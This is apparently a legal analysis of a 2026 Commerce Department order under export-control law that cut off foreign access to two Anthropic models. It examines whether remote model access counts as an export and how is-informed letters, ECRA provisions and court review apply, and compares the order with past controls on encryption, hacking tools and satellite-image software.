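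Commerce could try to distinguish these opinions by arguing that ordinary cloud software mostly processes what the customer puts into it, while a frontier model can supply know-how the customer lacked. That difference is real, but it lies in what the model's replies contain, so it supports a control on outputs rather than on access.

The Diffusion Rule is even more relevant, because BIS wrote it about frontier models. The agency said it was controlling where weights were stored so that people around the world could keep using the most advanced models through apps and APIs, on which it imposed "no new restrictions". In its conditions for approved data centers, BIS said that API access was not prohibited, and would be prohibited only if the government put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. BIS left itself room to restrict API access later, but evidently thought that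 this would take a further step. The rule was still in force in June 2026, so Lutnick's order contradicted his own department's regulations, at least in spirit.

### Distillation

The most ambitious argument for Commerce is that BIS should be able to treat access to a model like a copy of its weights, because a patient user can get much of what the weights would provide through distillation over time. Anthropic has warned of this danger itself, so it is badly placed to call it imaginary.

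Harvard Law Review argues by analogy to object code, which is excluded from what counts as a release. A skilled programmer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, though the process is slow and difficult. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of similarly laborious extraction should not make chatting with a model a release.

BIS has addressed a similar danger without calling it an export. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS told approved data centers to limit how fast information could flow out through any interface connected to the weights. If someone could extract the weights within six months, the operator had to offer only a narrow API and secure it against extraction. These conditions concern the theft of weights, but the same reasoning applies to distillation. BIS made operators responsible for preventing extraction while ordinary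 customers kept using the model.

The distillation argument is also too broad, because hardly any users are attempting distillation. It could justify limiting bulk queries or requiring providers to close the accounts of people caught distilling a model, but not treating a single question from a user in Toronto as an export of the model.

### Other arguments about access

Commerce might have a stronger argument under a lesser-known provision. Since December 2024, BIS has applied the same controls to "software keys" that let people use a program as it applies to the program itself. If BIS later imposes a license requirement on the program, the requirement covers new keys too. An API key is also a string of characters that lets a customer use software, and the cloud opinions do not protect a company that provides a license key. But a license key normally unlocks a copy that the customer has,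 while an API key gives access to an account on someone else's machine. Treating every login as a software key would undo most of BIS's longstanding position on hosted software. Lutnick did not cite the provision among his legal grounds.

Anthropic's side could also invoke § 734.7, the exclusion for published software and technology, though it is more useful as a response to Commerce's theory than as a standalone argument. Harvard Law Review calls the exclusion a "plausible out", and the regulation does mention subscriptions that anyone can buy. But subscribers to Fable 5 bought replies, and Anthropic never published the model that produced them. Mythos 5 was not open to the public at all. If using a model amounts to receiving it, as Commerce's theory holds, then Anthropic had already given Fable 5 to anyone who wanted it, which begins to look like publication. Anthropic would still have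 to show that it put no restrictions on passing the material on.

The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud-based services, and Commerce could argue that export controls should work the same way. That analogy may not hold, according to the Harvard Law Review, because the sanctions rest on a different statute, which covers foreigners' transactions and property as well as exports. That statute also bars the government from restricting "informational materials", a category that may include a model's replies.

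The regulations and BIS's statements about them make it unlikely that access alone is an export. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order and has employees in Canada, makes the same argument. BIS says that Part 734 sets out how far it has used its legal authority and does not define the limits of that authority. Perhaps ECRA would let the agency redefine "export" to include remote use. But Lutnick required a license for exports, reexports and transfers, and BIS's existing definitions of those terms apply.

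### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make much of this argument unnecessary by amending ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. According to Rozenshtein, the House passed it in January 2026. It was still pending at the end of June, when Mayer Brown wrote about it.

Under the bill, BIS could regulate the use of a controlled item over a network without having to show that a model had left the country or that a user had learned anything about its inner workings. The bill would not restrict anyone by itself. BIS would still have to treat the model or its weights as an item subject to the EAR, then decide which users needed a license. The control list has had no entry specifically for models or their weights since 4E091 was repealed.

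Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. The bill suggests this but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and a vote in one chamber does not change the law. BIS itself had been saying since 2009 that it lacks this power, which is stronger evidence.

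### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

BIS has restricted one kind of remote access without new legislation. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them in data centers in other countries, and under the 2009 opinion the rental was not an export. The interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap by controlling the chips according to their end use.

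According to Morrison Foerster, the new § 744.24 requires anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to get a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS used 4,800 units as one of the thresholds for its strictest category of chips, so the new limit equals 2,500 chips at that level, or fewer faster ones.

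Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading customers over several sites, because linked data centers count together. They may also need a license for chips that were originally shipped for a permitted use. If a data center in Malaysia buys 5,000 such chips for local banks and then rents most of them to a company in Shanghai, the operator needs a license, because the new use makes this an in-country transfer even though the chips haven't moved. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

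The approach has a precedent. In May 2025, according to Akin Gump, BIS warned that exporters could need a license for chips that would train AI models for Chinese companies, if they knew the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The new rule depends on an amount of computing power instead of that military purpose, and computing power is far easier to prove.

None of this requires BIS to call the rental an export, because the license requirement always applies to a chip that somebody has shipped or put to a new use. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the agency's old position on cloud computing but does not, on its face, overturn it. BIS (2026) described the rule in its press release as addressing remote access to chips and servers, and did not mention access to models.

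The rule is mild evidence against Commerce in the dispute over the June order. Five months after treating remote use of a model as an export, BIS wrote a rule about remote use of chips and took a less direct legal approach. That would have been odd if it had been confident in the direct approach. But BIS was not deciding anything about models, and an agency may prefer the safer legal approach without conceding that the other is unavailable.

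BIS could use the same technique on models only in part. It could require a license to send weights to Malaysia when the developer knows that they will serve certain customers, but if the weights never leave Virginia, there is no exported item whose end use BIS could control. BIS has another option for the users that Lutnick's letter was ostensibly about. Some of its rules restrict what Americans do even when they export nothing, including certain support for foreign military intelligence. An American company that knowingly gave such a user access to its model might break these rules, but they would not justify cutting off every foreign person.

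### Three cases

A hypothetical lab in San Francisco runs a closed model on servers in Oregon and has published the weights of an older one. A Canadian developer in Toronto asks the closed model to fix a payment form. An Indian engineer on a work visa copies the closed model's weights to a new machine in the lab. A student in Nairobi downloads the older model.

| Case | Control on weights | Control on outputs | Control on access |
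|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's prompt | No export, because the weights stay in Oregon | An export only if the reply contains a controlled item | An export on Commerce's June reading, but probably not under the EAR |
| Engineer's copying | Probably a deemed export to India | Does not apply, because she receives no reply | Does not apply to copying; on the June reading, using the model is a deemed export |
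| Student's download | Outside the EAR, because the lab has published the weights | The lab sends no replies | The student runs the model without the lab |

These answers can change with what the developer requests and where he is. A repaired payment form is not controlled technology. If he asks for and receives a program that breaks into a bank, the lab may have exported a controlled item to Canada, and whether it needed a license would depend on how BIS classifies the program. If he makes the same request while visiting Seattle, only the rule on deemed exports applies. The lab might then need a license to give him the source code but not the object code, even though only the object code is ready to run.

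Whether the lab needs a license for the engineer depends more on the date than on the place. From May 2025 to June 2026, it could let her handle the weights without one because BIS had exempted permanent employees and was not enforcing the control anyway. If the lab had received a letter like Anthropic's, it would have needed a license for her from then on. Since November 19, it has not needed one under the control list unless another entry covers the weights. Copying them is probably still a deemed export, however.

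The lab made the student's download lawful by publishing the file, without any decision by the government. Export law stopped applying to the file once anybody could download and share it. If the lab had emailed it to her a day before publishing it, that would have been an export to Kenya.

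## Letters to single companies as a way of making rules

Anthropic received the June order as an is-informed letter, which BIS normally uses for much smaller problems. For example, if BIS learns that a distributor in Singapore has been reselling the Colorado firm's gravity meters to a Chinese naval intelligence unit, it can send the firm a letter saying it now needs a license for any sale to that distributor. BIS doesn't notify the firm's competitors, who can keep selling to the distributor.

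### How a letter works

The EAR contain several provisions for such letters, each tied to a particular danger, such as weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick used one on military intelligence that dates from 2021. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a license whenever an exporter knows that an item is meant for a military-intelligence user in one of the listed countries. If the exporter doesn't know, BIS can impose the requirement by informing it of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up with such a user. BIS has to find a risk, but the provision doesn't require it to prove that anybody has diverted anything or to show the company any evidence.

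The company is bound as soon as BIS informs it. It can apply for a license, but BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so it would probably have refused an application from Anthropic under this provision. An applicant must also supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use. Anthropic would probably have had nothing to report about, for example, a Korean student in Ohio who wanted help with an essay.

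Violating a license requirement is expensive. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed reexports, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The penalty was twice the value of the transactions, the most the statute allows. BIS said that the company's compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test. A company that has received a letter naming its own products can't claim to have made that kind of mistake.

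A letter can stay in force until BIS decides to withdraw it. On June 12, Lutnick did not tell Anthropic what safeguards would count as adequate. On June 26, he wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that safeguards were now adequate for selected partners, Axios reported.

| | Is-informed letter | License decision | Published rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Commerce can act alone | Commerce, with State, Defense and Energy reviewing applications | Commerce, after the president notifies two committees of Congress |
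| Whom it binds | The company that receives it | The applicant | Everyone who exports the item |
| Who can read it | The company, unless somebody publishes it | The applicant | Everyone |
| Explanation | The reason for control, without evidence | Reasons before a denial | The intent and rationale, given to the committees |
| How it ends | Another letter | Expiry or revocation of the license | Another rule |

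Rozenshtein says BIS uses letters to avoid the delay of notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers the public's objections before adopting it. This is only part of the explanation, because ECRA already exempts BIS from the general duty to follow that procedure (§ 4821, reproduced in Justia's *Administrative procedure*, 2024). BIS can publish a rule that binds everyone at once, as it did with the November rule on remote computing.

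By sending a letter instead of publishing a rule, Commerce also avoided having to describe the dangerous models in terms that applied to OpenAI and Google. A rule would have required the president to explain the amendment in advance to the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees. As worded, that duty covers changes to the regulations but not a letter to one company.

### From chip letters to chip rules

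The best-known earlier letters concerned AI chips. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, and sent AMD a similar notice. These letters would not have bound another company with an equally fast chip. About six weeks later BIS published a rule that controlled chips above set performance levels, whoever made them.

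Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, and broader public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security. BIS sent Nvidia further letters in 2025, according to *License to Model* (2026), a commentary by the law firm HSF Kramer. In January 2026 the administration relaxed its policy on some advanced chips, moving from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters that met conditions on security, testing and production.

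A chip letter is easy to turn into a general rule because anyone can measure a chip's speed. In the June letter, Lutnick named two products but no property that made them dangerous. OpenAI could not have used the letter to determine whether its own next model needed a license, and BIS had no threshold to copy into a rule. No general control on models has followed, and in November BIS repealed its only entry on model weights.

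A letter lets officials act quickly when they learn that a dangerous item is about to leave the country and there is no time to draft definitions. But HSF Kramer's lawyers point out that requirements made this way are more volatile and prone to sudden reversal. Anthropic, for example, received three letters in 18 days, each with different rules.

### The military-intelligence provision

The regulation Lutnick cited, § 744.22(b), concerns military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a few countries under tighter restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. The order covered Canadians and South Koreans everywhere, although neither Canada nor South Korea is on the list.

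BIS defines a military-intelligence end use narrowly, as work such as building or repairing certain military items in support of a military-intelligence organization. A Russian officer's use of Fable 5 to find flaws in a hospital's network might not meet that definition, because the network is not a military item. But Commerce can also rely on who the user is. If the officer works for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, a risk of the model reaching him is enough. China's Ministry of State Security would not count as a military-intelligence user, because it is a civilian agency and falls under a different section.

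Commerce's best argument for a worldwide order is that spies can lie to get access. The regulation covers military-intelligence users from the listed countries "wherever located", and a GRU officer can open an account with a Toronto address. BIS also doesn't have to wait until a buyer in a friendly country has passed something on, which is why it could stop the Colorado firm's sales to Singapore. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give BIS's finding of risk some factual basis.

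This argument can justify worldwide reach but not an order covering every foreign person. BIS has the power to require a license for "specific exports", and a category that includes all exports to all foreigners is not very specific. If the possibility of a false identity were enough, BIS could require a license for nearly any sale to anyone abroad, and listing countries would serve little purpose. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". The case for including Anthropic's own foreign staff was even weaker, because the company knew who they were.

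A license requirement for users in the listed countries, and for anyone Anthropic had reason to suspect of working for those countries' military intelligence, would have fitted the regulation much better. But it would have changed little, because Anthropic already blocked China, and it would have left Fable 5 online, which officials did not want.

### The emerging-technology provision

Lutnick's other authority, § 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, is not tied to particular countries. In the text reproduced by FindLaw, the section requires Commerce to control certain emerging and foundational technologies. It also allows interim controls, such as "informing a person" of a license requirement, which can be done by letter. Commerce can fairly say that Congress expected it to regulate this way.

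However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires the president to run a regular process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must include a public comment period.

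The government has shown little sign of having done this for frontier models. Commerce had never used the provision against a commercial AI model, according to HEAL Security. Commerce could cite a November 2018 notice that listed AI among possible emerging technologies and invited comments. But Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* explains that the notice proposed no controls and sought help with Commerce's criteria. Comments on AI in general, seven years before Fable 5 existed, are weak evidence that anybody identified this technology.

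Interim controls are more naturally read as filling the gap between identifying a technology and publishing permanent regulations for it. Commerce might reply that they would be pointless if it had to finish a slow process before using them, which is a reasonable worry about emergencies. But Commerce must also consider restricted countries and likely end users when it sets the level of control, and that requirement is hard to reconcile with treating Canada and Russia alike.

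The same section bars Commerce from using this power on technology described in § 1702(b), the part of the sanctions statute that protects informational materials. This limit has received little attention. Harvard Law Review treats the EAR as lacking that protection. That may be true of the regulations as a whole, but Congress applied the protection to this power, one of the two that Lutnick cited. It is an open question whether a model or its replies are informational materials, and § 1702(b) has its own exceptions.

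Commerce could send a letter under § 744.22(b) without consulting anyone, but only because of a risk involving the listed countries. Section 4817(b)(1) would let it act worldwide, but requires a process that Commerce apparently skipped. Citing both provisions does not obviously let Commerce act worldwide without that process. Neither provision gives Commerce authority over the use of a model on its provider's servers if that use is not an export.

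### The House letter and Kessler's testimony

On June 18 two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access.

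The members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as emerging technology, and if not, why it thought it could skip that process. They mistakenly cited § 4817(b)(2)(B), which lists what Commerce must consider when setting a control. The comment period is in § 4817(a)(2)(C), so their question is still valid.

They requested a response by June 26, the same day Lutnick let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, gave some public answers in July at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He explained that State, Defense and Energy review license applications but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters.

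Kessler was right about the military-intelligence provision, § 744.22(b), which contains no such requirement. His answer does not work for § 4817(b)(1), where the interagency process determines which technologies Commerce may control. He could have argued that § 744.22(b) was sufficient by itself, but then Commerce would have had to defend the worldwide order under a regulation that covers a short list of countries.

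He also denied that Amazon's warning had prompted the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. That is an odd answer for a finding about military intelligence. CAISI can test whether a model writes attack code, but that does not show whether the GRU is likely to get an account.

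Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could get the next AI company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies now understood it could use them on anyone who didn't follow the path in the president's June executive order. The review in that order is officially voluntary, but Kessler was in effect telling companies that they might get a letter if they declined it.

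The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters rather than transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Some Republicans also questioned the agency's priorities. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier model releases but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". He had just defended an order that took two products away from their users worldwide, which makes this respectable general view of regulation less convincing coming from him.

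### What courts can review

A company that thinks a federal agency has acted unreasonably can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how agencies make decisions. A judge can set the decision aside if it is arbitrary or if the agency ignored required steps. Section 4821 of ECRA removes most of this recourse for export controls by exempting the functions officials carry out under the act from the APA's rules on public comment and judicial review, with two exceptions.

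The exemption is older than ECRA. Under an earlier export statute, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the government on agency procedure, licensing decisions were final and no court could review them, but a company facing a penalty could get a formal hearing and then go to court. In 1991 ACUS concluded that the exemption was unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it, but Congress kept an exemption when it passed ECRA in 2018.

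A company that receives such a letter has two poor choices. It can obey and have almost no way to contest the government's judgment, or it can ignore the letter, wait for a penalty and argue its case then, at the risk of prosecution. To get a ruling the second way, Anthropic would have had to keep serving millions of foreign users for months without knowing whether it was allowed to.

Some claims probably survive the exemption. A company can argue that an order violates the Constitution, for instance its protection of speech, or that the agency exceeded the power Congress gave it, which lawyers call an ultra vires claim. Courts rarely accept ultra vires claims, and usually only when an official has clearly broken a specific prohibition. A judge would therefore be unlikely to decide whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious. The argument about informational materials would have a better chance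 than most, because Congress phrased that limit as something Commerce "may not" do.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not sue over the order, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The San Jose company builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It filed its complaint in the federal court in Washington on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion wanted the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime.

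Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it argued that the order exceeded ECRA and the sanctions statute and violated the APA. The APA claim looks the weakest because of § 4821. Although Lutnick had not relied on the sanctions statute, Legion needed it to argue that the government was restricting informational materials. Its most promising claim was that Commerce had gone beyond ECRA, because a court might still hear that kind of argument.

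No judge ruled on any of this. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once its foreign staff could use the models again. Legion had done so by July 31, the date of Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The firm represented Legion, so its criticism of the order may be biased. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

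If Legion had continued its suit, the government would almost certainly have argued that there was nothing left to decide. Courts sometimes hear such a case anyway, if the dispute is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a ruling. The 18-day order was certainly short, and Lutnick had reserved the right to impose the requirement again. But Legion would have had to show that it was likely to face the requirement again itself.

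Future letters may escape court review in the same way. The developer usually has the best legal case, but it also has the most to gain from a quick settlement, and it needs Commerce's goodwill for its next model. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may get companies faster and better results than litigation. That is probably good advice for each company, but if they all follow it, no court will rule on the legal questions.

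### What kind of precedent remains

The June order set a precedent in administrative practice but not in case law. Commerce has shown that it can stop a launch by letter within hours, and its officials can reuse the text. No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful, so neither Commerce nor another developer can cite a judgment on that question.

The practice still changes how companies behave. According to the Cato Institute (2026), some scholars had mentioned before June that officials might one day use export controls this way, but the possibility did not affect AI companies' decisions. Now any company planning a launch has to consider it, and Kessler has made the same point.

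The episode would carry much less weight in court. Since 2024, federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they give the most weight to views the agency has held consistently. BIS had advised since 2009 that remote use of software was not an export, and the one letter that took a different view was in force for 18 days.

### The 0Y521 route

If Commerce wants a control that applies to every developer, it can create one faster by using the temporary 0Y521 category, as Mayer Brown suggests, than by drafting a permanent entry for the control list.

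Commerce first needs the agreement of the Defense and State departments. BIS then publishes a rule in the Federal Register that describes the item and states which destinations require a license. The classification lasts a year unless BIS extends it. During that time, the government decides whether to give the item a permanent entry, propose a shared control to its allies or drop the control. BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images. It required a license for every country except Canada and invited comments after the rule had taken effect.

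That answers much of the complaint about speed, because the 2020 rule was binding on the day BIS published it. It would also answer the House members' question about whether other developers should expect the same treatment. But BIS would have to tell the public which models it meant. The executive order on frontier models relies on a classified threshold, so exporters can't check their products against it. BIS would need a public measure of cyber ability or something cruder, such as the amount of computing used in training.

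A 0Y521 entry would also define only the controlled item. A lab would need a license to send a listed model's weights to Toronto, but BIS would still need a new definition of an export or the Remote Access Security Act to control a Canadian's remote use of the model on a server in Oregon.

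## Earlier export controls on software

If BIS writes a general rule for frontier models, it can learn from three earlier attempts to control software, which covered encryption, hacking tools and satellite image analysis. Each time, officials wanted to keep the software from foreign spies or soldiers without taking it away from everyone else.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the State Department controlled the export of strong encryption software as a munition because it made foreign communications harder for US intelligence to read. According to *Victory for Zimmermann, Fundamental Privacy Issues Remain* (1996), by the civil-liberties group CDT, the export limit was 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an eavesdropper might have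 to try.

In June 1991 the software engineer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Somebody posted it on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and it spread around the world. Zimmermann maintained that he had not put it online, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The Customs Service still investigated him for three years. In September 1993 a grand jury also demanded records from two companies that were selling PGP or planned to, according to Tech Insider's *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs*.

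Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason. One of them advised that anyone wanting to put encryption online had "better check with the State Department first", according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. By then PGP had become the de facto world standard for encrypting email, as its author told senators in *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996).

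As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that fills fewer than four printed pages. On June 30, 1992, he asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it, and officials told him on August 20 that he did, according to a 1996 court decision posted by the digital-rights group EFF. They also said he needed one for his academic paper about the program, but dropped that claim in 1995, after he had sued.

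President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the munitions list to the EAR at the end of 1996. BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, took over the licensing and controlled encryption more strictly than other software. The bureau's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) required a license for exports to every country except Canada and did not extend the exclusion for published software to encryption software. The controls applied to encryption code on a disk even though a printed book of the same code was exempt.

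The bureau said it was controlling the software's "functional capacity" to encrypt, not any ideas it might convey. Clinton also determined that exports could do harm even if foreign companies sold comparable products, and that this question was too sensitive for courts to review. Thirty years later, Anthropic pointed out that a Chinese model could find the same flaws as Fable 5, which is the argument Clinton had ruled out.

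The administration relaxed the rules for companies that promised to develop or sell products with key recovery, a system that would let officials with legal authority read encrypted messages without the user's knowledge. For two years, these companies could export 56-bit products that lacked key recovery, and officials checked their progress every six months.

### Bernstein, Junger and source code as speech

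Bernstein argued that the government was censoring him. In May 1999, two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. They compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, and concluded that requiring a license to publish the code was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before speaking.

Courts sometimes allow prior restraints that have strict safeguards, but the judges found that the licensing rules lacked them. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which left them almost unlimited discretion. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who was refused could not go to court. The dissenting judge argued that source code is mainly a tool, and that most people who download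 an encryption program want to use it and have no interest in its ideas.

This decision is famous for establishing that code is speech, but it has no force as precedent. After the ruling, the Department of Commerce said in a statement that its regulations "currently remain in full effect". That September, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court.

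Bernstein objected to the new rules too. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer promised that officials would not enforce several parts of them, and said officials did not want researchers to email them about every change to an algorithm. The judge then dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional, as Bernstein (2003) recounts in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*. She said he could return if he faced a concrete threat of enforcement. He had won four court decisions over eight years, but the government had rewritten its rules twice in that time, and no court had issued a final ruling on any version.

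Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, obtained a more durable ruling. In June 1997, he asked the bureau to classify encryption programs he wanted to post on his course website. It replied in about three weeks that four of the five programs were controlled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. The court didn't decide whether the encryption rules met this test, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new regulations.

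### Technical review from 2000

The White House announced those regulations in September 1999, and they took effect on January 14, 2000. They allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to private customers in most of the world after a technical review. This is the closest earlier case of the US government regulating a software launch. The bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) sets out the procedure.

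Suppose that a firm in Texas wanted to sell an encrypted email program in Brazil.

1. The firm sent the bureau a classification request, with a copy to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters.
2. In the request it described each encryption algorithm and key length, how the program processed data before and after encrypting it, and how the design kept users from altering the encryption. It had to include product documentation and, where applicable, the source code for the encryption.
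3. Thirty days after the bureau received a complete request, the firm could start selling to private customers unless it had heard otherwise. It did not have to wait for an approval.
4. The bureau decided whether the program was a "retail" product, meaning roughly one that was sold to the general public, worked without much support from the seller and had not been customized. If so, the firm could also sell it to foreign governments. If not, it needed a license for those sales.
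5. The firm reported some of its exports twice a year, though not retail sales to individual consumers.

The bureau said it used the review to classify products "and not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". It could suspend a company's right to export if information was missing or the review was not going properly. The second ground was worryingly vague, but the bureau had no general power to reject a product for being too strong. A company that disagreed with its classification could appeal within the Commerce Department.

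The main exceptions were exports to seven embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea, and products that let customers insert their own encryption. Exporters of those products usually still needed a license, presumably because officials could not tell from a review what a customer would add.

The company did not have to repeat the review for every new version. It could release patches if they did not change the encryption. If it only lengthened the keys, a corporate official had to certify this in a letter, which the bureau estimated would take 15 minutes. People who published source code that anyone could use without paying a fee did not need a review, but they had to email the bureau the web address by the time they posted the code.

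| Product | December 1996 | January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | One review, in as little as 7 days | One review, now for keys of up to 64 bits |
| Products with 56-bit keys | One review and a plan for key recovery | One review |
| Stronger products without key recovery | License, typically taking 40 days | 30-day review, then sale to private customers |
| Free source code posted online | License | Email to the bureau |

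Judged by the six elements, this was a regulated release with a weak power to refuse. Encryption triggered the rules, companies had to notify the government, and they faced the usual penalties for breaking export rules. But the review was about which category a product belonged in, and nobody had to show that the product was safe.

The government loosened the rules again that October. According to the Department of Commerce (2000), companies could now export to the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia, as soon as they submitted the request, instead of waiting 30 days. The EU had just eased exports among the same group of countries, and the administration did not want American firms to be at a disadvantage. Companies had also complained that the January rule was too complex.

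Competition and the growth of online commerce probably explain most of the change, since officials cited both and the new rules went far beyond what Bernstein had asked for. The lawsuits may have had more influence on the rules for free source code, which Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. The government removed most of their complaint by replacing the license with an email while the Ninth Circuit was preparing to rehear Bernstein's case.

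### Hacking tools

Encryption software does one thing, which officials can measure. Hacking tools are harder to control because attackers and defenders use the same ones. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on controls related to "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade or defeat a computer's defenses in order to take data or change how other software runs. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

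In May 2015, BIS proposed a rule to carry out the agreement. Exporters would have needed a license for every country except Canada. Security researchers objected that this would cover much of their ordinary work. For example, a researcher in Boston who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed a license to send the company the details of an attack that proved it, and the flaw would have gone unfixed while she waited. Multinational firms worried that they would need licenses to share such details with their own foreign staff.

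BIS never put the proposal into effect. The United States went back to the other Wassenaar members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. BIS then published a narrower rule in October 2021 to curb exports of hacking tools to China, Russia and other countries that might misuse them, according to *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021).

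BIS still required a license for the listed tools in principle, but it created an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports that covers most destinations. A company that meets the conditions, which depend on the country and whether the customer is a government, can export without asking permission or submitting its product for review. The exception does not apply if the company knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission. BIS was now looking at users and purposes, and had mostly stopped trying to separate good tools from bad ones.

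This made the rule more tolerable but still complicated. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warns that the exception depends so much on the facts of each sale that few exporters would benefit from it. That seems too pessimistic for a company selling to private customers in friendly countries. Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022) reports that BIS postponed the start from January to March 2022. BIS revised the exception again that May after public comments. Turning the international agreement into a working American rule had taken more than eight years.

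### Satellite images

BIS moved much faster with satellite-image software, which it put in the temporary 0Y521 category in January 2020. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) lists four features, and the control covers only software that has all of them. The program must:

- let a user pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface;
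- adjust the examples to a common scale, color and rotation;
- train a particular kind of neural network on them;
- use the trained network to find the same object in other images.

BIS considered license applications case by case, and the only exception to the license requirement was for exports involving the US government. Because the rule was so precise, a developer could tell within minutes whether it applied, and could probably also avoid it by removing one of the features, for instance by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands.

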